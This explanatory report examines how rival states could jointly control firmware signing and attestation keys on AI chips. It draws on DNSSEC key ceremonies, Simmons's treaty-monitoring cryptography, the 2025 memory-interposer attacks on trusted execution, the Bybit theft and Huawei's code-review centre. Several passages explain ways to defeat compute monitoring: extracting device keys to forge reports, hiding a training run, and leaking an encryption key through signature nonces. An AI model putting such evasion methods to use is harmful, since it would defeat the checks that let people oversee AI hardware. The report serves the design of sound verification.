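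ICANN had changed the key only once before. It postponed that first change from 2017 to 2018 because signals from resolvers suggested that too many lacked the new key, though the signals were unreliable. This time, Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one well before the deadline. About 3.5% also still had the original 2010 key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

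JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that four days after the switch, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems. Most evidence of harm comes from individual cases. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large failures in the first days, but mentions an administrator whose older Ubuntu mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, which delayed email.

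The clearest test is a year-old ASUS home router that Niiranen (2026) describes in *ASUS missed the key*. The new key had been public for 21 months, but the router's latest firmware, released on 31 August, still contained only the old one. Four of the ten domain names he looked up through the router failed, including two that supply Reddit's images. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers found all ten.

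States that want to replace an approver's key would depend on manufacturers and data-centre owners in the same way. If the table of approvers can change, the old key can sign the new one, but a chip that misses the update will reject everything signed afterwards. ICANN prepared for problems with its own key change by signing alternatives in advance. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists four sets of signatures for the last quarter of 2026, two of them for backing out of the change.

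The old key no longer signs anything, but resolvers still trust it. IANA plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root on 22 March. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules its deletion for 29 April and the next key's creation for 30 April. The old key needs as much protection as the new one until its last copy is deleted.

### What would happen if a government seized the building

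The root ceremony is good evidence that a group can look after a key for many years, recover from accidents and persuade outsiders that it followed the rules. It is much weaker evidence that a ceremony can withstand a hostile government, because both sites are in the United States and ICANN and Verisign are American organisations. When the service began in 2010, ICANN ran it "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce" (DNSSEC Deployment, *Root zone KSK practice statement issued*, 2010). The department gave up oversight in 2016, but American courts and police still have authority over the buildings.

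The officers come from many countries. The first group of volunteers included a Russian officer and a Chinese recovery shareholder. But they take part as individuals whom the internet community trusts, not as representatives of their governments. Russia could not block a signing by keeping one officer at home, because five of the seven would have to be absent to prevent a quorum.

The officers could not stop a government willing to use force, either. IANA requires each site to store everything needed to activate its HSMs, including the smart cards. A government that seized the Culpeper building could drill open the safes and boxes, take three cards, enter the published PIN and sign anything. The locksmith in 2020 needed only a few days to get through a safe, and the pandemic ceremony showed that the cards work without their officers in the room.

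For the DNS this may be an acceptable risk. IANA's policy calls *undetected* theft or misuse "completely unacceptable", but a raid would leave drilled safes and broken seals, so ICANN could start replacing the key. With AI chips, detection might come too late, because the intruder could already have signed firmware that hides a training run. If the public key is in the boot ROM, nobody can replace it.

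The cameras cannot record what happens inside the HSM. A device with a rigged random-number generator could produce keys that its maker could guess, and the ceremony would look the same. An American security certificate for the HSM may satisfy American users, but the Chinese government would want more assurance.

### What rivals could copy, and what they would have to replace

Rivals could copy most of the routine. The timed script, numbered seals, offline computer and hash read aloud all help a suspicious witness notice a substitution, as would a second site and signatures prepared for emergencies. Each side would need to bring its own cameras, because it has little reason to believe video its rival recorded and could have edited.

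The five states would have to replace the shared HSM. Under a multi-signature scheme, each state could build its own HSM, keep it at home and have its own officials operate it. A raid on one country's site would then give the raider one of the five signatures. The HSMs could come from five different makers, so a flaw in one would not expose the others.

When several parties share one key, the most difficult part of the ceremony is assuring each of them that nobody kept a copy. Giving each state its own key makes this unnecessary. Washington doesn't need to know how many copies Beijing has of its own key, because a second copy gives Beijing no additional power. The same is true of shares in a threshold signature if the states create them jointly. Washington would still have some interest in how well Beijing protects its key, since under a 3-of-5 rule a thief could sign with keys stolen from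 the three most careless states.

The states would still have to do two things together. Before the chip is produced, their representatives would meet to exchange public keys. Each state would prove that it has the matching private key by signing a random number that the others chose. They would then hash the complete table of keys, take the result home and compare it with the value in finished chips. Later, whenever they approved firmware, they would have to make sure that they were all signing the same file. For that they would only need to compare hashes by telephone.

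### Seismometers on enemy territory

Simmons reached a similar arrangement from a different starting point. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons and was developing equipment to verify a ban on underground tests. The United States would bury seismometers in the Soviet Union to detect explosions, and the Soviet Union could do the same in America. Simmons called the country where the instrument was buried the "host" and the country receiving the data the "monitor".

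The host would control the cable, so it could replace the record of an explosion with a recording from a quiet day. The monitor therefore needed proof that each message came from the instrument unchanged. Encryption would have helped, but then the host could not have seen what was leaving its territory. The Soviet Union was unlikely to accept a sealed foreign box that sent out coded messages, because it would have looked much like a spy's transmitter. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the Soviet position was that attempts to verify military activities without disarmament were "tantamount to espionage".

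The instrument could send its data unencrypted, with a short code attached that it computed from the message and a secret key. The host could then read every message but not alter one, as long as the instrument's casing erased the key when anybody broke in. But the monitor also had the key, so it could have invented the record of a Soviet explosion. This would have hurt an honest monitor too, because Moscow could have called the record of a real test an American forgery, and no other country could have told who was right.

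Public-key signatures let anyone check a message without being able to forge one, but whoever creates the private key might keep a copy. Simmons addressed this in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) by combining two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only "the part of the whole which he contributed". The host and the monitor would each supply a signing unit with its own key, and a message would count only if both signatures were valid, so neither could forge one alone. Anyone could still read the whole message.

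A neutral country could add a third unit, which would help if the host tried to discredit an embarrassing record by publishing its own private key. A forger would still need the neutral country's key, so other states could still believe the record. Simmons concluded that nearly two decades of work had produced "a complete technical solution."

His design uses a unanimous multi-signature on data leaving the site, whereas flexHEG applies signatures to firmware arriving there. But he assumed that a suitable instrument already existed and that the only danger was interference with its data. A seismometer is fairly simple, so two countries can both study it, but a GPU is so complicated that a dishonest designer could make it produce false data before the data reached any of the signing units. Every signature on the false report would then be valid.

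### Messages hidden in a signature

Simmons found another danger while studying a separate plan to count American missiles. The United States would have moved its missiles among a larger number of shelters so that the Soviet Union could not destroy them all in a first strike. Soviet inspectors needed to know how many missiles there were without learning where they were. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), which draws on Simmons's later history, describes a cryptographic module that would authenticate the American answers. Simmons realised that if the Soviet Union controlled how the module computed its codes, the codes could also reveal a missile's location.

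He called this a subliminal channel and explained it in a 1984 paper with a story about two prisoners. A warden carries their messages and insists on reading them, but lets the prisoners add codes that prove who wrote each one. If each message has several valid codes, the prisoners can agree that one code means "tonight" and another means "tomorrow". The warden sees only an innocent message with a valid code.

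Modern signatures can carry much more hidden data. In the toy Schnorr signature that states A and C made with FROST, the main formula was z = r + c·s, with a challenge c of 2, a private key s of 11 and a result z of 13. Anyone who knows the private key can recover the nonce r by subtracting 2 × 11 from 13, which gives −9, or 8 modulo 17. The nonce should have been random, but a dishonest device could have chosen 8 to encode a message. With a real key, the nonce has room for about 32 bytes of hidden text, and anyone without the key sees an ordinary signature.

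A spy who doesn't know the private key can still receive a few bits through a signature. The device tries different nonces until the last ten bits of the signature match the intended message. Ten bits can identify one shelter among 1,024. Finding a match takes about 1,024 attempts on average, which a computer can make in moments.

An AI chip that signs attestation reports for a foreign verifier could leak secrets in the same way. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 31 billion reports, so nobody would steal one this way. But a single report could carry a 256-bit encryption key, which might unlock an encrypted copy of the model that the thief had already obtained.

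According to ScienceBlogs, the US National Security Agency accepted that Simmons's method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. It is easy to prevent with some signatures, such as RSA with fixed padding, which allows only one valid signature for each message, so a device can't hide information in its choice of signature. Some newer schemes compute the nonce from the message and the private key, but an outsider without the key cannot check that the device did so. The host can instead add its own random number to the nonce after the device has committed to one. A dishonest device could still send a little information by answering late or pretending to fail, though the host might notice if this happened often.

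### Sharing a secret that nobody chose

Simmons also worked on keys that several parties must control together. In 1990 he and Ingemar Ingemarsson, a Swedish information theorist, published a way to divide a secret without a dealer who knows all of it, partly because countries dealing with each other often have nobody they all trust.

Each party picks its own secret number, and the shared secret is the sum of those numbers, modulo 17 in this example. If A, B and C pick 4, 9 and 15, the sum is 28, so the shared secret is 11. Nobody knows the 11 until all three reveal their numbers. To let any two of them recover it, each also splits its own number between the other two. B might give 2 to A and 7 to C. If B is later absent, A and C add those pieces to get 9, then add their own 4 and 15 to get 11 again. A alone has only its own number and one piece of each of the others, from which it can learn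 nothing about the shared secret.

Each party could also choose whom to trust with its pieces, so a state might give them only to its allies. But B could hand out false pieces, and A and C would not find out until they needed them. Recovering the secret also puts all of it on one machine. FROST, with its usual method of creating keys, avoids both problems.

### How the test-ban network signs its data

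A worldwide network now does much of what Sandia had in mind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, but an organisation in Vienna already operates its International Monitoring System. The planned system has 321 stations and 16 laboratories to detect earth tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. The host countries own the stations and usually run them.

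Stations sign their data with a private key kept in protected hardware on site, and the organisation in Vienna certifies the matching public keys. The data are open to every member state. This meets the host's demand to know what is leaving and the other states' demand for proof of origin. The stations have long used DSA, an American signature standard. Simmons showed in 1993 that it was easy to hide messages in DSA signatures. This is less of a concern here than it would have been in a Soviet borehole, because the host runs the station and can inspect its equipment.

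This arrangement does not need a separate signing unit for each rival, mainly because stations around the world can detect an explosion. A host could use a machine to create false vibrations beside its seismometer, and the station would sign the resulting data correctly. But more than 20 stations detected North Korea's small first nuclear test in 2006, so a single station sending false data would have contradicted all the others. A training run produces no comparable signal abroad. Unless inspectors have taps or power meters at the data centre, the chip's signed report may be their only direct evidence.

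## Whether attestation keys can be split

States can share control of most of the keys behind attestation. Officials can jointly sign endorsements, reference values and revocations, much as they would sign firmware. The device key is different because a chip has to use it alone, many times, inside a building that belongs to the state under inspection. In 2025 researchers extracted comparable keys from server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

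### What the states can sign together

| Part of attestation | Who controls it today | Can several states control it jointly? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of device keys | The vendor | Yes, if verifiers require several signatures |
| Reference values | The vendor | Yes, in the same session as the firmware |
| Revocation of chips | The vendor | Yes, but a chip's owner should not have a veto |
| Use of the device key | The chip | Not usefully |

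Joint firmware signing needs a chip that accepts a new key, but joint endorsements and reference values don't, because the verifier that checks them is ordinary software that each state can write for itself.

Reference values are the easiest to share. When the approvers sign a firmware version, they can work out which hashes a chip running it should report and sign that list too, so that the vendor cannot change it alone. The list has to allow for legitimate variation, such as the repaired Hopper GPUs whose measurements changed. A joint list settles in advance what counts as a pass, whereas a state with its own private list could fail its rival's chips whenever it liked.

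A partial model already exists for endorsements. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that any organisation could sign a certificate containing the unique identity number of each processor it manages. A verifier does the vendor's normal check, then compares the number in the chip's report with the number in the organisation's certificate. The method needs no new hardware, and the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors. Intel already ships a similar feature for its own chips. Five states could each issue such a certificate, and a verifier could require all five.

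The vendor could still cheat, because the states would have signed an identity number and the vendor could certify a second key under the same number. Sakurai chose the number because attestation keys change with every security update, so signing the keys would mean constantly reissuing certificates. But on Nvidia's H100, the device key in the fuses stays the same and certifies the attestation key, so the states could endorse the device key instead. The vendor could then forge a report only if it had kept a copy of the private key.

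A quorum could not guard the device key in the same way. If 10,000 chips each attested once a day, the states would have to co-sign 3.65 million reports a year. They could automate this, but their equipment would receive only a request from a distant chip and could not check whether the report was true. Splitting the key between the chip and an outside server has the same weakness, since anyone who stole the chip's share could send the server the same requests. The server could refuse to serve a chip the states had revoked, but a revocation list already does that.

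### Where a device key comes from

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard for deriving keys from a random secret unique to each chip. At power-on, the boot ROM hashes the secret together with a measurement of the next piece of firmware, passes only the result to that firmware, and locks the secret until the next reset. The firmware derives a key pair from the result and can repeat the process for the next stage. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key, which has no certificate.

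AMD's server processors derive attestation keys using the firmware's version number instead of its contents. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that the chip hashes its root seed repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. Version 10 receives the result after 245 hashes and version 11 after 244. Hashing version 11's value once more gives version 10's, but the hash can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks into version 10 cannot compute version 11's key. Anyone who obtains the root seed can compute every version's key.

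Both designs assume that nobody outside the chip has the secret. If the factory's equipment generates it and writes it into the fuses, the factory can keep a copy. Sakurai assumes that vendors know either the attestation key or the secret it is derived from. AMD presumably keeps the seed or something close to it, because its certificate service supplies a certificate for each chip's key at each firmware version, and a newer key cannot be computed from an older one. Nvidia says it keeps the public half of each H100's device key, but an outsider cannot check that it kept nothing else.

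### Enrolling a chip together

Rival states could make such a copy much less likely by taking part when the chip gets its key. The procedure below is hypothetical. It lists, for each step, what manufacturers or their customers already do and what would be new.

Suppose two states, A and B, enrol a chip using the same toy arithmetic as the FROST example, which takes powers of 8 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 103.

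1. The chip picks a random private number, 3, whose public version is 100, the remainder of 8³. Generating a key inside the device that will use it is existing practice in HSMs.
2. State A's equipment picks 6 and B's picks 2, with public versions 9 and 64. All three parties publish hashes of their public versions before revealing them, so that nobody can choose last. This step is new for chips, though it borrows from distributed key generation.
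3. Each state sends its private number to the chip over its own shielded cable. The chip adds 3, 6 and 2 and keeps 11 as its device key. This is also new.
4. The states multiply 100, 9 and 64, which leaves 23, the public key that belongs to 11. Each sends the chip a random challenge and checks the signed reply against 23. Challenging a chip is existing practice, but here the reply also shows that the chip used both contributions.
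5. Inspectors from both states watch the chip answer from inside a shielded test socket, so that it cannot pass the challenge to a computer elsewhere. They record its serial number and set aside a random sample for dismantling. Factories already test chips in sockets, and Aarne and Petrie have proposed the sampling, but joint inspection would be new.
6. Each state signs an endorsement with the chip's public key, model, serial number and an expiry date. Vendors already sign such certificates alone. To avoid 20,000 separate signatures each, the states could sign one list for a whole batch.
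7. The serial number and public key go into a register, and each state keeps a copy. Secret Labs, which runs a confidential computing network, has joined other operators in a consortium called Proof of Cloud, whose members verify where each other's servers are. That is a precedent for a shared register, but among companies with a common interest.

A manufacturer that rigged the chip to pick 3 would still need both the 6 and the 2 to know the device key. One honest state is enough to keep the key secret, provided it delivers its number privately and then erases it. The procedure also prevents the vendor from certifying chips that exist only in software, because no state would endorse a key without seeing the chip that holds it. It cannot rule out a hidden way for the chip to send the key out later.

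The sum in step 3 works for a device key that the chip stores. If the chip derived its device key by hashing, as in DICE, the states could have it mix their numbers into the secret, but they couldn't check that it had. The chip could instead store one jointly made key and use it to certify DICE keys that depend on the firmware.

Chips already in data centres have their keys, so the states could only inspect, endorse and register them. This would give the states a reliable count of the chips but would not rule out copies of the keys in the vendor's files.

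### The attacks of 2025

AI servers contain ordinary processors as well as GPUs, and those processors have their own attestation keys. Intel's SGX protects a program's memory from the rest of the computer, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on these features, each using a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

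| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Extracted protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

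All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result. Intel's early SGX chips used a stronger method, but they only had to protect a small amount of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) links the weaker method to the need to encrypt up to a terabyte. Earlier work, the paper notes, had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

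The stolen keys came from machines that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With one of these keys, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer. The WireTap researchers similarly concluded that a thief could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

The researchers passed Nvidia's attestation while running work without protection by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. According to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, this worked because Nvidia's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine. A joint register would make such borrowing harder, since the borrowed GPU would appear under its own serial number, perhaps in the wrong country. The memory interposers also can't be used directly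 on an H100, because its main memory is inside the same package as the processor. The evidence against GPU device keys is therefore indirect, but it shows how far a commercial design can fall short when the owner of the machine is the attacker.

The vendors mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such an owner. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the same reason. Intel told Goodin that stronger memory protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers. According to SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM, Intel also said that some of its processors have an encryption feature that can give additional protection. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk to GPUs.

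These replies are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company guards its machines and has little motive to attack them. Secret Labs likewise called the attack "effectively impossible in a data center", where certified providers control access. Under an arms agreement, however, the state being checked controls access. It can take its time opening the servers, and it may have a stronger motive to do so than anyone else.

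### A root seed taken by software alone

The next year, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only software and without opening the server. They exploited both a flaw in how the chip loads old firmware and the lack of write protection on its fuses. An attacker with the seed can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

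Because the write protection was missing, Shen and Qin could also make a chip trust a public key of their own and then run firmware signed with it. Requiring five states to sign firmware would therefore not help on a chip whose owner could replace the five public keys.

They reported the flaws to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a notice about the loading flaw in May. Their results apply to Milan and don't establish that later processors, or GPUs, have the same faults. In 2021 other researchers had already obtained the same seeds on three generations of AMD processors by disturbing the chip's voltage. The secret in the fuses couldn't be read directly then, and it still couldn't be in 2026.

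### One stolen key under five signatures

Suppose Beijing declares 10,000 jointly enrolled chips, and its engineers extract the device key from one of them and copy it to an ordinary computer. When Washington sends a challenge, the computer signs a report containing the hashes of approved firmware. Washington's verifier finds five valid signatures on the endorsement, including Washington's, and accepts the report.

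The states correctly certified that this key belonged to this chip on the day of enrolment, but the engineers made that statement misleading afterwards, so a sixth signature would make no difference. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on privately proving facts about a person, says that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

The value of a stolen key depends on what the agreement uses attestation for. If inspectors count chips against a register, each stolen key can stand in for only one chip, so the engineers would need 2,000 keys to hide 2,000 GPUs. That is an obstacle, though perhaps a small one. Goodin says the physical part of TEE.fail takes three minutes. If an attack on a future AI chip were equally quick, the physical work on 2,000 chips would take 100 hours.

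If the verifier checks only whether an endorsement is valid, without looking up the serial number, a thief with one key could impersonate any number of chips. One key is also enough to steal secrets if the states send them to any chip that passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated something close to this on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential programs. Every validating computer held the same master key inside SGX, so by attacking one computer, the researchers could obtain the key and read what the whole network was meant to keep private. States could avoid that mistake by encrypting each secret to a named chip, but a thief with that chip's key would still get the secret, which might be the weights of a powerful model.

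One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals for flexHEG is that nobody can use a stolen key to falsify a device's claims. There are four obvious ways to get closer to that goal.

### Revocation by quorum

The states could strike a compromised chip from the register. Sakurai points out that an organisation with its own certificates can do this immediately, without waiting for the vendor, and that the extra check takes a verifier almost no time. If each chip has its own endorsement, the owner loses only that chip rather than a whole product line.

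If revocation requires all five approvers to agree, a state can protect its own compromised chips by refusing, but if any one approver can revoke, a hostile state can disqualify its rival's data centre. A sensible compromise might require agreement from three of the four states that don't own the chip.

Knowing which chip to revoke is the greater difficulty. Battering RAM can leave no trace, according to KU Leuven, one of the two universities that developed it. Two machines using the same key at the same time would reveal the theft, but the engineers can avoid this by keeping the real chip offline while the copy is in use.

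Revocation is also much less useful against a flaw that affects every chip of a model. Ordinary software flaws can be handled less drastically. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found five vulnerabilities in TDX and describes the recovery process Intel then planned, in which verifiers could check that a machine had the repaired version. In AMD's design, too, new firmware brings a new key that the old firmware could not compute. But an attacker who already has the root seed can compute each new key as well. The states would then have to stop trusting the whole model and might, as Baker and colleagues warn, have to replace it, at a cost of billions of dollars for a large data centre.

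### Endorsements that expire

Endorsements could expire after three months, like the firmware in Aarne and Petrie's plan, but this would protect against undetected theft only if the thief couldn't renew them. If a chip can renew its endorsement over the network by answering a challenge, so can a computer with a copy of the chip's key.

Expiry helps if renewal involves an inspection visit. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 declared chips have been moved to a secret site, while software answers attestation requests in their place. Inspectors who ask to see 100 chips chosen at random have about an 87% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 10 chips have been moved, the chance is about 10%. Inspectors also won't detect that a key has been copied if its chip is still in the rack.

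The inspectors could make any old copy of the key useless by repeating the enrolment at each visit and giving the chip a new key. Fuses burn only once, so the designers would have to include spares. Forty keys of 256 bits, enough for a new one each quarter for ten years, would need 10,240 fuse bits before any error correction. The engineers could still extract the new key as soon as the inspectors left, unless something stopped them from opening the server.

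### Enclosures that show tampering

A seal therefore works well with a short-lived endorsement. Inspectors could check the seals when they renewed the endorsements, and use cameras between visits. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient for an agreement that only verifies compliance, since the aim is to ensure that nobody can open many devices unnoticed.

The key could also come from the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall and deriving the key from the mesh's electrical properties, which differ slightly between enclosures. This is a physically unclonable function (PUF). Cutting the mesh changes these properties, so the device can no longer compute its key or sign reports. The mesh needs no battery, but computing the key may take seconds. Some attacks would finish before then, so the device might also need active sensors.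 The mesh-derived key would also have to certify the jointly made key or encrypt it in storage.

The attacks of 2025 all targeted the connection between a processor and its memory modules, so an enclosure around the processor alone would have missed them. Enclosing a whole tray of processors, memory and GPUs would protect that connection, but it would make repairs and cooling harder.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that such enclosures work. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest US security rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model had been broken, and it is unknown whether they could withstand an attack by a government laboratory. They are also small cryptographic processors, which produce far less heat than AI chips. An enclosure would not have stopped Shen and Qin, who did not need to touch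 the hardware.

### Several keys in one machine

The last option is to use several device keys instead of one. Simmons wanted a seismometer's host and monitor to each supply a signing unit. Similarly, a sealed AI server could contain three signing units from makers in different countries. Each unit would have its own key, and a verifier would require all three to sign the same report.

This helps only if the units fail separately. If all three keys were in the fuses of one chip, a single flaw like Milan's would probably expose them all. Three units that kept their keys in the same encrypted memory would all be vulnerable to the same interposer. The units would need separate secrets, separate code and preferably different designs. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for the guarantee processor, with versions from several makers running the same instructions and comparing the results.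 They warn that adding units also creates more chances for a compromised one to sabotage the chip.

If all three must sign, a thief needs three keys, but one broken unit stops an honest chip from attesting. If two are enough, the chip can still attest after one unit fails, but a thief needs only two keys. The two-key rule is probably adequate for counting chips, because a cheat has to repeat the theft thousands of times while inspectors keep visiting. For releasing a model's decryption key, one success is enough, so the states would do better to require all three and accept the breakdowns.

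## Whether co-signers can know what they approve

Whether states jointly sign firmware, endorsements or reference values, their officials end up approving hashes. Matching hashes show that the states signed the same file, but not what the file does. If Nvidia sent a 48-byte hash to five governments and each simply signed it, their signatures would add almost nothing to Nvidia's own, because every government would be relying on Nvidia's description of the file. In 2025 a cryptocurrency exchange lost more than $1.4 billion because its signers relied in much the same way on a description of what they were approving.

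### Three valid signatures on the wrong transaction

The exchange, Bybit, kept ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet that paid out only after three authorised people had signed. On 21 February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. North Korean state hackers then took 401,347 ether and other assets. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the theft:

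1. The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit's staff used to prepare and approve transactions. They added code to the site two days before the theft, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. The code acted only on Bybit's wallet and one other, so the site worked normally for everybody else.
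2. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the code replaced it with a different transaction just before the signer's device signed.
3. The code then restored the original details on the website but kept the new signature, so the next signer would also see an ordinary transfer.
4. Once they had three signatures, the hackers submitted the substitute transaction themselves. It moved no money. It changed one stored value, the address of the program that controlled the wallet, to the address of a program they had written. They could then empty the wallet without any more signatures.

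Rivas and colleagues assume that the website showed Bybit's signers the intended transfer. The hardware devices holding the signers' keys received the real transaction but would have shown it in a form that was hard or impossible to read. One field contained a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0. Even a careful signer might have accepted this, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the signers did not check the full details on their devices.

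Nobody forged a signature or stole a key. The three signers all relied on the same website, so ten would probably have made the same mistake. Rival states face a similar danger, since a firmware update can also replace the program that counts the signatures.

### Five things an approver needs

| What the approver has | What it rules out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The source code | Approving firmware that only the vendor can read | The vendor may ship a file built from different code |
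| A build that each state can repeat | A shipped file that doesn't match the source code | Flaws in the source code, and anything the build tools add |
| Trusted build tools | Hidden code added by the tools | Flaws in the source code |
| An independent display | A file swapped at the moment of signing | Bad firmware, correctly displayed |
| A public log of everything signed | Secret versions for chosen targets | Bad firmware that everyone can see in the log |

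Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the file that the chip runs. Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files, because the tools may insert the date or a folder name, or put pieces of code in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences. Each state would use an agreed set of tools to build the firmware from the source code on its own computers, then hash the result. If all five hashes match the vendor's, the states know that the file came from that source code. Each state then signs the hash it calculated itself.

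A compromised compiler could still undermine every co-signer's check. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that inserted a back door whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it also inserted the code for doing all this into the new compiler. If five states used such a compiler, their files would match, but all would be compromised.

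David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for hidden traps in a compiler. A second, unrelated compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, producing a new compiler, which then translates the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no trap, the result should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. The test can miss a trap that both compilers contain, so Washington and Beijing would each want to supply a compiler. If the chip's processor uses a private instruction set, there may be no second compiler to use.

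To address Bybit's problem, each state's signing device would display the hash it was about to sign, and an official would compare it with the hash from the state's own build. If an update only changes a preset number, such as a cap on training runs, the device could also show the new figure. Rivas and colleagues make a similar point about Bybit, whose wallet had far more functions than it needed. A simpler wallet could have described each transfer in readable terms and left out the function that the hackers exploited.

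A public log would list the hash of every file the approvers had signed. Its keeper hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole list. Proving that one entry is among a million takes only 20 hashes, so a chip could require the proof before loading new firmware. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this would make it harder for three states to sign a secret version for use against the other two. A state could also learn from the log that a thief had used its key. The keeper might show different lists to different readers, so each state would keep its own copy and compare its final hash with those of the other states. The chip would also need evidence that all five states had seen the entry, because three dishonest states could otherwise create a separate log to show the chip.

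### Eight years to match eight builds

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone networks, and the British government wanted to know whether it was safe. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, where staff with high-level British security clearance examined its source code. Huawei paid for the centre, which had 39 staff at the end of 2019. An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of Britain's cyber security agency chaired the board in later years, and its deputy chairman was a Huawei executive.

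The inspectors first tried to match the source code to the shipped software in 2011. They failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. The board's early annual reports were still reassuring. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2016 the board reached the same conclusion and said that early work on matching "shows promise". Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated the conclusion but also disclosed the missing code and Huawei's inability to build a product the same way twice.

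In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board said it could offer "only limited assurance". Huawei had sent the complete code by then, but after much work on four trial products, the engineers could reproduce the build of only one. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) found that no British operator had been able to install even that version, and it called matching builds "impractical at any useful scale" with Huawei's methods. Some compilers gave different results from the same code, and the build machines contained leftovers from earlier products.

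By the 2020 report, the inspectors had matched eight builds, but each had taken special effort because Huawei's normal process still didn't produce repeatable builds. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) also gave a figure of eight for 2020, and noted Huawei's commitment to provide build matching for all its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. It found no overall improvement in software quality.

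For joint signing this is discouraging, especially as the British standard was looser than the one that co-signers would need. The HCSEC Oversight Board required a rebuilt file to be equivalent to Huawei's but not necessarily identical, whereas a single different bit would give each signer a different hash. But Huawei was trying to repair an old and very complicated build process. Designers of a small new processor could make its builds repeatable from the start, and a treaty could require every data centre to use the same version. (Huawei supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, and the inspectors had to study each one.)

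A dispute that did not involve Britain also disrupted the centre's work. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on its export blacklist, which delayed the centre's purchases of testing tools. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it operating. American restrictions had also led Huawei to replace American parts in its products, and the British agency advised operators to stop buying some of those products because it doubted that it could still evaluate them properly. States that agree on joint review would therefore need export exemptions for the reviewers' equipment.

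### TikTok's code and Oracle

Under the plan that TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance, described for the United States, the American software company Oracle would inspect all the app's code, compile it and deliver the result to the app stores. TikTok could not then show Oracle one version and ship another, but everyone else would have to trust Oracle. Rival states can avoid having to trust a single builder if each builds its own copy.

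TikTok (2025) said in February that special centres gave Oracle and independent inspectors access to its full source code. The arrangement changed in January 2026, when a joint venture owned mainly by American investors took over TikTok's American business. ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture. The venture is responsible for reviewing the code, "assisted by" Oracle, according to terms published by Silver Lake, one of the investors.

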